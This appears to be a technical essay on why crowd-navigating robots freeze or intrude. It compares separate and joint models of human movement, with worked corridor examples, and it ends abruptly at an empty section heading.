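# Why robots freeze or push in among people: separate and joint models of human movement

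## How a robot plans a path among people

Social robot navigation is the problem of moving a robot through a space where people are also walking, such as a hospital corridor, a warehouse aisle or a museum hall. It is called crowd navigation when the people are many and close together. The robot needs a forecast of where people will go, because a gap that is open now may have closed by the time the robot gets there. Forecasting is difficult because people also respond to the robot. The planner, the program that chooses the robot's path, must therefore include an assumption about how people react to an approaching robot, even if the assumption is that they do not react.

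A delivery robot is moving down a corridor as two colleagues walk toward it, side by side and talking. If all three keep going straight, there isn't enough room to pass. Usually one of the two people drops half a step behind the other, the robot keeps to its side, and everybody gets by.

A planner can be wrong about these two people in opposite ways. It can treat their present line as fixed, find that the line fills the corridor, and stop or turn back to look for another route. This is called freezing, when a robot stops or makes a needless detour because its planner rates every way forward unsafe although a workable one exists. Freezing is not always harmless. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, describes a run in a university cafeteria in which the robot swung so far aside to make way for people that it hit the wall.

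The planner can also predict a gap that never opens. The two colleagues are deep in conversation and haven't noticed the robot, and it drives onto the floor where they are about to step. This is intrusion, in which the robot moves into space that a person is using or about to use because its planner wrongly predicted that the space would be free. Liu, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Intention Aware Robot Crowd Navigation with Attention-Based Interaction Graph*, penalized intrusion when training a simulated robot. They drew a circle around each person's forecast position at each of the next several time steps. The robot lost 20 points for a real collision, 10 for entering a circle for the next time step, and 5 for the step after that, with the penalty halving for each later step. If the forecast is wrong, a robot can stay out of every circle and still cut off somebody who turns.

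### The planning loop

Most planners discussed here work in a loop called receding-horizon planning, or model predictive control. *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* (Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues, 2026) gives a general form of it.

The robot observes its own position and those of the people around it, and keeps a short history of them. A forecasting model uses that history to predict people's paths over the next few seconds. Two very simple models are the static forecast, which assumes everyone stays where they are, and the constant-velocity forecast, which assumes each person keeps their present speed and direction. *Winding Through*, a 2021 paper on crowd navigation, uses constant velocity in its baseline planner, which it describes as ignoring any interaction between people.

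Next the planner scores candidate paths for the robot. Stratton and colleagues add up weighted penalties for distance from the goal, entering people's personal space, and running into the edge of the workspace. The weights set the trade-off between delay and distance from people. The robot carries out only the first step of the path with the lowest total penalty, then takes new observations and plans again.

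A bad guess about where somebody will be in four seconds matters little if the robot can replan after half a second. Replanning also lets the robot respond to reactions it did not predict. If someone unexpectedly drops back, the next observation shows it, and the robot can adjust its path. But replanning has limits. A robot that has stopped gives people little to react to, so its next plan may look much like the last. A robot that has already committed to a gap needs time and space to stop.

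### Putting a price on a path

A forecast is a spread of possibilities, and the planner has to choose one path against all of them. Trautman does this with an expected cost:

J(f_R | z) = ∫ c(f_R, f) p(f | z) df

Here f_R is one candidate path for the robot, from now to the end of the planning period. The letter f stands for the future paths of all the people together, and z for everything the sensors have recorded so far. The term c(f_R, f) is the cost if the robot takes path f_R while the people take paths f. Trautman uses the length of the robot's path plus penalties for collisions. The forecast, p(f | z), is how probable each set of human paths is, given the observations. The integral sign and df mean that the planner adds up cost times probability over every way the people might move. The result, J, is the average cost of that one robot path. The planner calculates J for the candidate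 paths and chooses the one with the lowest value.

The same formula can make a robot freeze or intrude if the forecast gives it the wrong probability of a collision, as some invented numbers for the corridor show. Suppose waiting for the pair to pass carries a penalty of 5, a collision carries a penalty of 100, and getting through without trouble carries none. The expected penalty for going ahead is then 100 times the probability of a collision, so the planner goes whenever it puts that probability below 5%. If the two colleagues have seen the robot and would make room 98 times in 100, the expected penalty is 2, and the robot should go. But if the forecast has them holding their line 90 times in 100, the planner calculates a penalty of 90, and the robot freezes. If they have not seen the robot, and going would end in a collision 30 times in 100, it should wait. But if the forecast puts the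 risk at 1%, the robot goes ahead and intrudes.

Some planners set a limit on the risk of collision instead of weighing it against efficiency. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) had a small drone reject any path with more than a 1% chance of collision and then pick the most efficient of the rest. A robot planning this way can freeze if every path exceeds the limit. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that a planner requiring absolute safety from an uncertain forecast may hardly be able to move.

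### Who gives way

The formula does not specify where the forecast comes from, and planners differ on this. Trautman distinguishes three kinds of model by how each one treats the robot's own path.

The robot's path does not appear in p(f | z), so the predicted paths of people are the same whatever the robot does. The robot therefore has to do all the giving way, which in the corridor means waiting. This is called independent prediction. In the planning method that goes with it, predict-then-plan, the robot forecasts people's paths, treats the forecast as fixed, and plans its own path around it.

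Many such planners make a further simplification by forecasting each person separately from the other people. In Liu and colleagues' simulation, people avoid one another but ignore the robot. The researchers chose this deliberately, because if people had made way, the robot could have earned a high score by learning to force everyone aside. Fisac and colleagues also assume that people do not react to the robot, because a person will expect a small drone to keep out of her way. It helps if she does step aside, but the plan does not rely on it.

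The forecast p(f | z, f_R) depends on the robot's path, f_R. The planner gets one forecast of the pair when it tries "keep right at walking pace" and another when it tries "stop". Trautman takes this to mean that people respond to the robot's path by giving way, and rejects the approach because a robot that plans as if it can steer the crowd will be obnoxious and possibly dangerous. That criticism is fair for a model in which everybody always yields, but the notation does not require such a model. A forecast that depends on the robot's path can include a person who walks straight on. The forecast also depends heavily on whether f_R is treated as a path that somebody merely observes or one that the robot imposes.

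The joint model, p(f_R, f | z), treats the robot's path as an unknown, just like the people's paths. The planner looks for the most probable set of paths for everyone at once, and everyone gives way a little. In the corridor, the robot keeps right and one colleague drops back. Trautman chooses this approach. If a person won't give way, the model initially predicts that she will, but her observed movements increasingly outweigh that prediction as the robot gets closer, and the robot goes round her.

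Planners do not always fit one category. *SICNav* (Samavi, Han and colleagues, 2023) describes a planner that computes the robot's path and the people's paths in a single optimisation, which sounds like the joint model. However, the optimisation models each person as solving their own small collision-avoidance problem in reaction to the robot's motion, which is closer to a forecast that depends on f_R. Checking what a planner assumes about giving way is therefore safer than relying on its label.

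### When the forecast is wrong

People who write about freezing and intrusion often blame "bad prediction". That covers several different faults, and they call for different repairs.

A forecast can be too uncertain, as when a person is walking in a straight line but the model spreads her possible positions over half the hall. Simple trackers inherently do this. Trautman shows that in the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking moving objects, the spread grows with every step into the future when no new measurements come in. Far enough ahead, the possible positions of different people overlap and leave no clear floor between them. Samavi and colleagues explain freezing this way. A more precise model of each person would help here, although Trautman argues that in a dense enough crowd, even perfect forecasts made separately for each person leave the robot stuck.

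A forecast can also be too certain, as when the model puts nearly all its probability on a narrow strip and the person steps outside it. A margin based on the model's actual errors can correct this without slowing the robot much. Febbraro, Rollo and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Error-Tightened MPC for Socially Compliant Crowd Navigation*, ran 300 pairs of simulations in which a robot had to avoid a moving obstacle, with and without a margin that the planner estimated from its own forecasting errors. The margin cut the share of runs with physical contact from 10.0% to 1.33% and added 0.68 seconds to the average trip. The obstacle was generic, so the result is evidence about calibration but doesn't show how people would have responded.

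A forecast can also fail because the model behind it has the wrong structure. In an example from Fisac and colleagues, a drone's model assumes that a person is heading for a known spot by the most direct route, with one adjustable number for how closely she sticks to it. She walks around a coffee spill that the model leaves out, and no setting of the number makes the model predict that. If the number is set high, the drone relies heavily on the model, holds its course and comes dangerously close to her, while a low setting makes it rely on the model less and take large detours.

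A model is misspecified in the strict sense only when its structure is wrong, meaning that the true pattern of behaviour is not among the patterns it can express, whatever values its adjustable numbers take. More data cannot correct this error. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) proves that, under suitable conditions, a learner with such a model becomes more and more convinced of whichever available version is closest to the truth. Closeness here means a small Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another. Similarly, when a straight line is fitted to points on a curve, more points fix the line's position more precisely but leave it straight.

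A planner whose model leaves out people's reactions to the robot cannot learn that people step aside for it, even from a thousand hours of data in which they do. The closest it can learn is that people in corridors sometimes swerve for no reason, so it widens its forecast, and the fault looks like too much uncertainty. A model with the wrong structure can just as easily be overconfident. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) describes how a model that is mistaken about what a person wants can produce forecasts that are both very confident and wrong. Watching a frozen robot therefore cannot show whether it needs a better-tuned model or a different kind of model.

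### From museum guides to a named problem

The first robots to spend days among crowds of strangers were museum guides. RHINO worked in the Deutsches Museum in Bonn for six days in 1997 and gave tours to more than 2,000 visitors. *Experiences with an interactive museum tour-guide robot* (Burgard, Cremers and colleagues, 1999) reports that every quarter of a second its software ruled out all speeds and turns that would inevitably end in a collision with an obstacle. From the rest, it favoured those that were fast, pointed the robot towards its goal and left clear space ahead. RHINO moved at up to 80 centimetres per second, too fast to stop on the spot. At busy hours, crowds sometimes forced it to change its map and take a detour.

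Some visitors repeatedly blocked the robot's way to drive it out of the exhibition area, towards parts of the museum with a staircase and other hazards that its sensors could not detect. Burgard and colleagues concluded that safety must not depend on people behaving well, a concern that applies to every later proposal to rely on human cooperation.

MINERVA, at the Smithsonian in Washington, came after RHINO, and other museum robots followed. Sun, Baldini and colleagues (2024), in *Mixed strategy Nash equilibrium for crowd navigation*, note that these robots treated people as obstacles that do not react. That worked well enough in thin crowds, but it limited speed. The builders of one guide robot deliberately kept it slow so that it would not constantly make emergency stops. To improve on this, researchers began forecasting people's movements. But they still assumed that the robot's actions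 do not affect how people move, and *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (2017) classes nearly every study before 2010 as predict-then-act, another name for predict-then-plan.

The term "freezing robot problem" dates from 2010, when Trautman and Krause used it in *Unfreezing the robot* for what happens when the surroundings pass a certain level of complexity and the planner rates every forward path as unsafe. Both the term and the design it criticized are still in use. *NavThinker* (2026) reports that many planners still take their forecasts as fixed inputs. Some do so deliberately. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), a dissertation, develops planners that assume others will not help avoid collisions.

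Papers differ on why robots freeze. *TASC* (2026), a paper on service robots in crowds, attributes freezing to planners that do not model how people make room, so its description of the problem already assumes one cause. Samavi and colleagues attribute it more immediately to uncertainty that grows until no path looks safe enough.

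## The case that separate predictions cause freezing

In a 2010 paper, Trautman and Krause argued that a robot freezes because its planner assumes that people will walk the same paths whatever the robot does. Other researchers had blamed uncertainty, but Trautman and Krause thought that neither the forecast for each person nor the uncertainty around it had much to do with the problem. Trautman's thesis and a 2015 journal paper develop the argument, which has become a standard explanation of freezing. The argument holds up, but it supports a narrower claim than the one people usually cite it for.

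### A floor under the cost

Take a hall of fixed size and a robot whose planner looks a few seconds ahead. Give the planner the best forecast possible, the exact path that each of n people will walk. Only one way for people to move is left, so the expected cost J shrinks to a single term. In Trautman's thesis it becomes:

J(f_R | z̄) = c(f_R, z̄₁, …, z̄ₙ)

Here z̄₁ to z̄ₙ are the known paths of the n people, and c is the same cost as before. The planner can change only f_R, the robot's own path.

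Another person in the hall can add a collision penalty to some of the robot's paths but cannot lower the cost of any of them, so the lowest cost available to the planner stays the same or rises. That person's path also takes up floor that the robot might have used. Trautman concludes that as n grows, the paths fill the hall and the lowest cost rises without limit. Well before that, every way forward has a higher cost than standing still, and the robot freezes.

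The argument assumes that people's paths stay the same when the robot chooses a different one and, less obviously, that newcomers spread out. Fifty people walking in single file along one wall leave the rest of the hall open, and the fiftieth adds nothing to the robot's cost. The cost also cannot grow forever, because a real hall holds only so many people. These gaps matter little in a busy cafeteria, where people cross from every side and the robot stops as soon as moving has a higher cost than waiting.

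Real forecasts are vaguer than this. Trautman argues that vagueness can only raise the cost of the robot's path, because it spreads some probability of meeting a person over floor that the person's true path leaves free. This holds on average, but not in every case. Suppose a robot can pass someone on the left or the right, the person is equally likely to step to either side, and a collision has a cost of 100. A planner that knows which way the person will step picks the other side, at a cost of zero. A planner that doesn't know has an average cost of 50 whichever side it picks. With a well-calibrated forecast, the average cost of choosing a path before knowing what people will do is never lower than that of choosing it afterwards.

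The average is enough for the argument. The cost cannot fall below what it would be with a perfect forecast, and this minimum rises as more people arrive. Better models of each person, or a cap on the spread of the forecast (the usual remedies at the time), can bring the cost closer to the minimum but cannot lower the minimum.

### Three people abreast

Three people can be enough to make a robot freeze. A robot 0.6 m wide that keeps 0.2 m of clearance on each side needs a gap of 1.0 m. In a corridor 4 m wide, three people walk towards it abreast. Each is 0.5 m wide, and their centres are 0.8, 2.0 and 3.2 m from the left wall. That leaves 0.7 m between neighbours and 0.55 m between each outer person and the wall. The corridor has 2.5 m of free width, two and a half times what the robot needs, but no single gap is wide enough, so the robot stops.

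Better tracking barely helps. If the forecast is uncertain by 0.1 m on either side of each person, the planner treats the 0.7 m gaps between neighbours as 0.5 m. Perfect tracking would restore the full 0.7 m, which is still too narrow for the robot. But if two neighbours each move 0.15 m away from the other, less than the length of a hand, the gap widens to 1.0 m and the robot can pass.

*Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) defines this geometry formally. Ω is the smallest distance that the robot's collision avoidance must keep from anyone. When the people in front of the robot stand still, are all within Ω of it, and leave less than 2Ω between neighbours, the planner rates every forward speed as unsafe. Measured from centre to centre, Ω in the corridor is 0.75 m, the sum of half the robot's width, the clearance and half a person's width. The three people are 1.2 m apart,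 which is 0.3 m less than the robot needs, and the small shift adds that 0.3 m.

The rest of the corridor can be empty, so the number of people per square metre is a poor guide to whether a robot will freeze. One person close to the robot is already a dense crowd locally, and a robot that ignores how she will respond may swerve or stop for no reason. The survey *Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation* (2021) criticises the impression that trouble starts only above some density, which the freezing proof gives because it describes what happens as a crowd grows. The proof deals only with the limit, so the evidence that one person can be enough comes from cases like the corridor.

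Lowering the collision penalty can stop a robot from freezing, but it can also make the robot push in among people. According to *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes*, a planner that treats people as independent of the robot predicts a much higher probability of collision than the true one, and lowering the collision penalty to compensate leaves the robot miscalibrated. In the example of the two talking colleagues, the penalty is 5 for waiting and 100 for a collision, and the forecast gives them a 90% chance of holding their line. If the collision penalty is cut to 5, going ahead has an expected penalty of 4.5, less than the 5 for waiting, so the robot goes. That is the right choice if the colleagues have seen it. But a planner that leaves out reactions makes the same forecast for colleagues who have not seen the robot, so the robot drives at them too.

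### Interacting Gaussian processes

Trautman and Krause's remedy starts from a separate forecast for each person and then ties the forecasts together. They called it interacting Gaussian processes.

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole curves, which here are paths through time. It has a mean path and a covariance function, which sets how far a path may stray from the mean and how smoothly it bends. Trautman built the covariance function from terms for straight walking, gentle curves and sensor noise, and fitted its four adjustable numbers to recorded tracks. Each new observation of a person rules out curves that pass too far from where she was. A destination works like an observation from the future, such as "at the pizza counter in about eight seconds". The robot has its own Gaussian process, with its goal as the future observation.

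The model multiplies all these distributions together and adds a term for interaction:

p(f_R, f | z) = (1/Z) · ψ(f_R, f) · ∏ p(f_i | z_i)

The product ∏ runs over the robot and every person, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The interaction term ψ makes near-collisions improbable. It is itself a product, with one factor for every pair of agents at every time step:

1 − α exp(−d² / 2h²)

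Here d is the distance between the two agents at that moment. The number h sets how far the repulsion reaches, and Trautman took it from the closest approach between pedestrians. The number α sets the repulsion's strength, which he kept between 0.9 and 0.99. With α at 0.99, the factor is 0.01 for two agents on the same spot, 0.40 when they are h apart, and 0.99 at three times h. The factor therefore removes nearly all the probability of paths that meet, while barely changing that of paths that stay well apart.

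The resulting distribution is no longer a Gaussian process, because two people walking straight at each other can pass on either side, and each side has its own peak. The planner therefore samples one path for the robot and one for each person from their own Gaussian processes, treats the set as one possible joint future, and weights it by ψ. After many draws, it looks for the most probable joint future and carries out the first step of the robot's path in it. The robot follows the path the model predicts for it, so there is no separate planning stage.

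An example with invented numbers shows how this gets a robot through the corridor. Suppose the Gaussian process for each of the three people has a standard deviation of 0.15 m across the corridor. A shift of 0.15 m then multiplies the probability of a person's path by 0.61, and if both of the robot's neighbours shift that far, the combined factor is 0.37. Their shifts leave a robot in the middle of the gap 0.75 m from the centre of each neighbour instead of 0.6 m. With h at 0.5 m and α at 0.99, the extra distance multiplies ψ by about 1.7 for each time step that the robot spends beside them, or by about 5 over three steps. The terms for the distances between the people hardly change. Since 5 times 0.37 is nearly 2, the future in which the neighbours move apart is almost twice as probable as the one in which they keep to their original paths and the robot squeezes through.

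### When somebody does not yield

The same arithmetic explains how the model can stop predicting that people will make room. As a person keeps walking straight, her Gaussian process should narrow around that line. If the standard deviation for both neighbours falls to 0.05 m, a shift of 0.15 m is three standard deviations, and two such shifts, one by each neighbour, multiply the probability by about 0.0001. A fivefold increase in ψ cannot make up for that, so the model favours futures in which the robot waits or goes round.

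The model has evidence of where a person is walking, but not of whether she is willing to move. Someone who always steps aside in the last two metres and someone reading her phone both walk straight until then, so the model treats them alike. If the forecast narrows early, the robot gives up on a person who would have made room, and if it narrows late, the robot may already be too close to stop. ψ encodes the assumption that people make room, and it stays the same however stubborn a particular person turns out to be.

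Trautman later criticized the original interaction term himself. *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* calls it static and generic because it makes the same adjustment for every pair of people, regardless of their individual tracks. In *Real Time Crowd Navigation from First Principles of Probability Theory*, Trautman and Patel (2020) derive a theorem that, for forecasts built from Gaussian processes, an interaction term with its own adjustable parameter adds an unwarranted assumption about how flexible people are. They infer flexibility from the forecast's covariance instead, treating a wide forecast as a sign that the person is ready to compromise.

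A forecast can be wide because a person is willing to make room, but also because the robot has seen them for only half a second. A robot that treats every wide forecast as willingness will expect the most room from the people it knows least about. In *Move Beyond Trajectories*, Sun, Baldini and colleagues (2021) also object that such models hold willingness fixed during an encounter, even though a person who has already moved well out of the way will not move much further. Their later work uses game theory. Trautman and Patel themselves concede that very little is known about what form the interaction term should take.

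A planner that models cooperation correctly can still intrude on people if it searches badly, because the most probable joint future is much harder to find than to define. Sampling each path separately works only if some of the draws fit together. In the corridor, the planner needs a draw in which the left-hand person drifts left, the middle one drifts right, and the robot heads between them. Such draws quickly become rarer as the number of people grows. *Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation* takes seven people who can each move in eight directions at each of 20 time steps, about three seconds in total, and counts 8¹⁴⁰ joint futures. A million samples consistently produced unsafe and inefficient paths. Trautman and Patel found that a sampling version of the model was unsafe in 17% of runs on recordings of real pedestrians. It had produced no collisions in a simulator, which they attributed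 to the simulated people being too flexible.

### A first test on recordings

Before building a robot for a crowd, Trautman tested the model on more than eight minutes of video filmed above a doorway at ETH Zurich. He picked ten cases in which a pedestrian had made her way through other people, and gave the planner her start and goal. For comparison, he ran a noncooperative planner that predicted each person's most probable path and then planned its own.

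Over the ten runs, the real pedestrians covered an average of 378 pixels of the video image, the interacting model 370, and the noncooperative planner 403. The noncooperative planner's paths were about 9% longer than the interacting model's, a difference of roughly two and a half shoulder widths (a person's shoulders were about 13 pixels wide). Trautman judged this planner inappropriate for very dense crowds, and the thesis describes it as nearly always taking evasive action. In these runs, though, the detour was modest, and the robot reached its goal every time.

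The safety results are less clear. Trautman counted any separation above 13 pixels as safe. The noncooperative planner failed that standard in three of the ten runs, the interacting model in one, and the human pedestrians in four. But the noncooperative planner also kept the largest average distance from people, at 28 pixels, compared with 23 for the interacting model and 21 for the pedestrians. Ten runs are too few to show which planner is safer.

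A more basic limit of the test is that people in the video had already made room for the pedestrian whose place the planner took. A planner that followed nearly the same path therefore had a clear space, and one that went elsewhere could not cause anybody to step aside. The recordings can show that the interacting model correctly predicted an opening, which counts in its favour, but not that people would make one for a robot. Trautman acknowledges this, and later ran the planner on a real robot in a university cafeteria.

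### Waiting, timing and following

The freezing argument covers a fixed few seconds. Crowds thin out, and a robot that stops for three seconds while a group passes has usually made a good plan. The proof is therefore weaker than it looks for a receding-horizon planner, because the lower bound on cost may fall again by the next round of planning.

Whether waiting works depends on how long the crowd lasts and whether the robot has somewhere to wait. *Robot Navigation in Constrained Pedestrian Environments using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) tested the planner that comes with ROS, a widely used set of robot software. As the simulated crowd became denser, this planner more often failed to find a path and kept replanning until time ran out. The robot had few collisions because it was not moving.

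Stopping in a tight space also relies on other people's cooperation, just as moving does, and it leaves all of the adjusting to them. In the corridor, a robot 0.6 m wide does not fit into the 0.55 m between the outer person and the wall, so if it stops where it is, the three people have to make room for it. A planner that predicts fixed paths and then stops the robot is predicting that somebody will walk into the robot.

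In more open space, a robot that doesn't count on anyone yielding can still do better than wait. *Dynamic Channel* (Cao, Trautman and Iba, 2019) treats each pair of neighbouring walkers as a gate that widens and narrows as they move. The planner uses constant-velocity forecasts to calculate when each gate will be wide enough, and times the robot's arrival to match. Suppose the middle person of the three is falling behind the others at 0.3 m per second. Her distance from each neighbour after t seconds is √(1.2² + (0.3t)²), which reaches the necessary 1.5 m after three seconds even though nobody has made room for the robot.

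Cao and colleagues tested this planner in 3,120 trials on replayed recordings of pedestrians. It succeeded more often than two rival planners in all five recorded scenes. The recorded people could not react, so none of its success came from people making way for the robot. The worst performer was a "wait-and-go" robot that drove straight at its goal and stopped whenever someone came too close. It did badly partly because the test counted a failure whenever a person came within a metre of the robot, even if the robot was standing still and a real person would have walked round it.

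Sathyamoorthy and colleagues have the robot steer away before it gets stuck. Their planner predicts the future positions of people converging on the robot's path, draws a boundary around those positions, and chooses the smallest turn that avoids the area. They report over 80% less freezing than with earlier methods. They aimed to reduce freezing in crowds of up to one person per square metre without assuming cooperation, and they accept that beyond a certain density freezing is hard to eliminate without people's help. Some of the detours may also be unnecessary by Trautman's standard, if the people ahead would have moved aside.

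A robot can also benefit when people cooperate with one another. In *HiCrowd*, by Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026), the robot picks a group already walking in a suitable direction and follows it. In the corridor, a robot close behind someone going its way could use the gap that the three people open for her. Zhu and colleagues report less freezing both with replayed pedestrians and with simulated ones who react to the robot. The weakness of following in general, as Cao and colleagues point out, is that the main flow of people may not be going where the robot needs to go.

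These results count against the claim that a robot needs a model of cooperation to move through a crowd at all. In moderate crowds, timing and early detours solve much of the problem. The original argument still applies where every gap will stay too narrow unless the robot approaches.

### What a perfect forecast would contain

The most quoted part of the argument is that even perfect prediction would not keep the robot from freezing. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) repeats it, as do Sathyamoorthy and colleagues. This cannot be a result about forecasting in general, although the wording suggests it is. A truly perfect forecast of the corridor would include two of the three people parting when the robot reaches them, and a planner with that forecast would drive on.

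The problem is that the proof keeps the people's paths, z̄, fixed while the planner tries one robot path after another. That is legitimate if people ignore the robot. If they respond to it, z̄ matches only one particular robot path and is out of date when the planner considers a different one. In the corridor, the true forecast for a robot that turns back is that the three people stay abreast, but the true forecast for a robot that heads for the left-hand gap is different. Trautman proves that a perfect forecast of the first kind doesn't help a robot trying to get through. His own diagnosis, that the forecasting model is "agnostic of the navigating robot", is more accurate than the slogan.

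When people ignore the robot, perfect prediction has only one meaning, and it works well as long as the crowd leaves room. Liu and colleagues gave a simulated robot people's true positions over the next five time steps, and it reached its goal in 94.0% of runs. *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* (2026) describes a simulator of this kind, in which 20 people who don't react to the robot share a space 12 m by 12 m, or about seven square metres each. At that density, a robot with good forecasts seldom needs people to react to it.

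Including people's reactions to the robot in a forecast is difficult because those reactions depend on what the robot will do, which the planner is using the forecast to decide. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) call this a "chicken-and-egg" problem in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*. In their example, a pedestrian's next position depends on her current position and intentions and on the car's position and controls. Data on pedestrians who cross in front of a slow car does not show what they will do if the car accelerates. Their planner starts with a wide safety margin, observes how people behave under the resulting plan, and revises the margin, allowing each time for how much a change of plan could change behaviour. *AToM* (2025) describes the same circularity in forecasting human movement, where predicting people's actions from the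 robot's plan makes the planning problem recursive.

Anyone who asks for a forecast that includes reactions therefore accepts Trautman and Krause's main point, that people's paths depend on the robot's, but need not accept their remedy. A planner could instead use a separate forecast for each path it considers, without ψ, a joint distribution over everybody's paths, or the assumption that people generally cooperate.

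A robot may not be able to tell from its own records whether such predictions are right. If it turns back because it expects the three people to stay side by side, they do stay side by side, and the prediction looks accurate in its log. To learn whether they would have moved apart, it needs data from robots or people that approached the gap.

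## The case for keeping separate predictions and correcting their confidence

Many designers accept that people react to robots but still leave those reactions out of the forecast, mainly because of the risk to people. If a planner assumes a person will step aside and she doesn't, the robot may hit her. If she steps aside when the planner hasn't assumed it, the robot gains some room. People also have no obligation to help the robot. A nurse hurrying along a ward should not have to work out where a delivery robot is trying to go, and in practice many people don't try. When Stratton and colleagues had 80 people share a small workspace with a robot, the participants often failed to return its cooperation.

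Separate forecasts are also easier to check. If a forecast puts someone two metres further along the corridor in two seconds, anyone with a recording can check whether she was there. A planner that forecasts reactions makes a different forecast for each path it considers, but the robot drives only one of those paths, so only that path's forecast can be checked against a recording.

Simple forecasts are also fast to compute. In Stratton and colleagues' experiment, the loop of forecasting and planning ran 50 times a second with static or constant-velocity forecasts, 20 times a second with a neural network that forecasts everyone's paths together, and 8 times a second with a planner that optimises the robot's and the people's paths together. Pilot runs showed that even 8 times a second was enough for their robot, which moved at no more than 0.3 m/s, but the difference matters more for faster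 robots.

A separate forecast isn't necessarily cautious, though, because it leaves out people's harmful reactions to the robot as well as their helpful ones. People can step to the same side as the robot, or block it on purpose, as visitors did to the museum guide robot RHINO. A designer who doesn't want safety to depend on how people behave therefore also needs to give the planner a realistic estimate of how wrong the forecast could be. Researchers have proposed several ways to get one.

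### Counting on observations still to come

A forecast of where a person will be in five seconds is vague, but the robot will watch the person for most of that time before it gets there. Du Toit and Burdick, in *Robotic Motion Planning in Dynamic, Cluttered, Uncertain Environments* (2010), made the planner account for these later observations.

In the simple tracking models they used, a new observation moves the centre of the estimate of a person's position to where she now seems to be, and shrinks the spread around that centre. The planner can calculate the shrinkage in advance, because it depends only on how accurate the sensors are and how erratically people move, but it cannot predict which way the centre will move, since that depends on what she does. So for each future step, the planner calculates as if the sensors will find her exactly at her predicted position, which leaves the centre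 unchanged and shrinks the spread as a real observation would. It then looks for the best path that keeps the chance of collision with each person at or below 1% at every step.

Accounting for future observations makes the predicted spread much smaller. With the noise levels in Du Toit and Burdick's simulations and an observation every half second, the standard deviation of a person's position in each direction works out at about 1 m after five seconds if the planner ignores future observations, but stays near 0.13 m if it accounts for them. The simulated sensor has an error of 0.1 m, so Trautman is roughly right that the method holds the spread at the level of measurement noise.

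Du Toit and Burdick simulated two discs, 4 m apart, moving towards a robot. A planner that ignored future observations planned a detour around both discs, while their new planner, which accounted for those observations, planned a path between them. They then ran 200 simulations in which two discs crossed the robot's way. The new planner took the shorter path in 72% of them, and its path was at least 20% shorter in 17.5%.

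Replanning can achieve some of this without the new method. When the robot had to drive along the edge of a fixed obstacle, the older planner's first plan swung wide and never reached the goal. But the robot drove a similar path under both planners, because the older one revised its plan as observations came in.

The smaller spread describes how well the robot will know a person's position when it gets there, rather than how well it can predict that position now. Using the smaller figure is safe only if the robot will still be able to swerve or stop in response to what it learns. The planner does not check this. It plans one sequence of movements, assuming that everyone will be where expected, and leaves any adjustment to later rounds of planning. That is usually reasonable on an open floor, but a corridor leaves less room to adjust.

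### A gap between two people

An invented example shows how this fix for freezing can make a robot push in. A robot 0.6 m wide is in the middle of a corridor 4 m wide. It needs 0.2 m of clearance on each side, so it needs a gap of 1.0 m. Two people, each 0.5 m wide, are walking towards it with their centres 1.0 m and 3.0 m from the left wall. Their inner edges are 1.25 m and 2.75 m from that wall, which leaves a gap of 1.5 m between them.

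People drift sideways as they walk. Suppose that each person's sideways position has a standard deviation of 0.3 m by the time they meet the robot, and that the planner keeps clear of everything within two standard deviations of a person's expected position. It then has this much room:

1.5 − 2 × (2 × 0.3) = 0.3 m

The robot stops. Now suppose that the planner counts on future observations and uses 0.05 m instead:

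1.5 − 2 × (2 × 0.05) = 1.3 m

The robot goes, but the people's drift still has a standard deviation of 0.3 m. A person who drifts 0.25 m inwards, or 0.83 standard deviations, breaks the robot's clearance. The probability of this is about 20% for each person, so if the two drift independently, the chance that at least one of them does it is 1 − 0.80², or 36%. A person who drifts 0.45 m inwards, or 1.5 standard deviations, touches the robot. The probability of this is 6.7% for each person, so the chance of contact with at least one of them is 1 − 0.933², or 13%. The planner uses a standard deviation of 0.05 m and therefore calculates the chance of broken clearance as less than one in a million.

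These figures are for a robot that drives straight on without replanning. A robot that replans can move towards the middle of whatever gap the two people leave, so it comes too close to them only when the gap becomes too narrow. The width of the gap depends on both people's drifts, which have a combined standard deviation of 0.3 × √2, or 0.42 m. The gap falls below 1.0 m in about 12% of passes and below the robot's width of 0.6 m in just under 2%. Perfect replanning would therefore prevent two thirds of the broken clearances and most of the contacts. Real robots do worse, because they detect a drift late and need time to move over.

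In the other 12% of passes, no position between the two people gives the robot its full clearance, so it has to stop well short of them and give them time to go around it. Stopping between them would make any contact gentler but wouldn't increase the sideways distances.

The cautious setting of 0.3 m also makes a planner give up the 64% of passes that would have kept the full clearance even without replanning. How far below 0.3 m a designer can safely go depends on the robot's brakes, steering and reaction time, which a forecast of where people will walk does not include.

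### Crossing in front of somebody

A robot can also intrude where there is plenty of room if its forecast gets a person's speed wrong. Stratton and colleagues point out that if the forecast underestimates how fast she is walking, the planner can calculate that the robot has time to pass in front of her, and the robot then blocks her way.

Suppose a woman is 4 m from the point where the robot will cross her path. The robot predicts that she will walk at 0.9 m/s and arrive in 4.4 seconds. It moves at 0.3 m/s and must travel 1.1 m to get fully across, which is her width plus its own length. That takes 3.7 seconds, so the planner has it cross. But she is actually walking at 1.3 m/s and arrives after 3.1 seconds, while the robot is still in front of her.

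Replanning helps only if it happens early. After one second, the robot is 0.3 m into her path and can still back out before she arrives. After two seconds, she is 1.4 m away, and the robot can neither back out nor finish crossing in time. A wider margin to her left and right would not have helped, because the error is along her path. When she reaches the robot, the forecast places her 1.2 m behind her actual position.

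Simple forecasts make this error in predictable situations. A static forecast makes it for anyone who is walking, and a constant-velocity forecast makes it for someone standing at a workbench who is about to leave. Sathyamoorthy and colleagues predict a person's speed from the free space ahead, but cap it at a preferred speed of 1.3 m/s that they assume for everyone. Their planner would therefore underestimate the speed of someone in a hurry.

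### Losing confidence in the model

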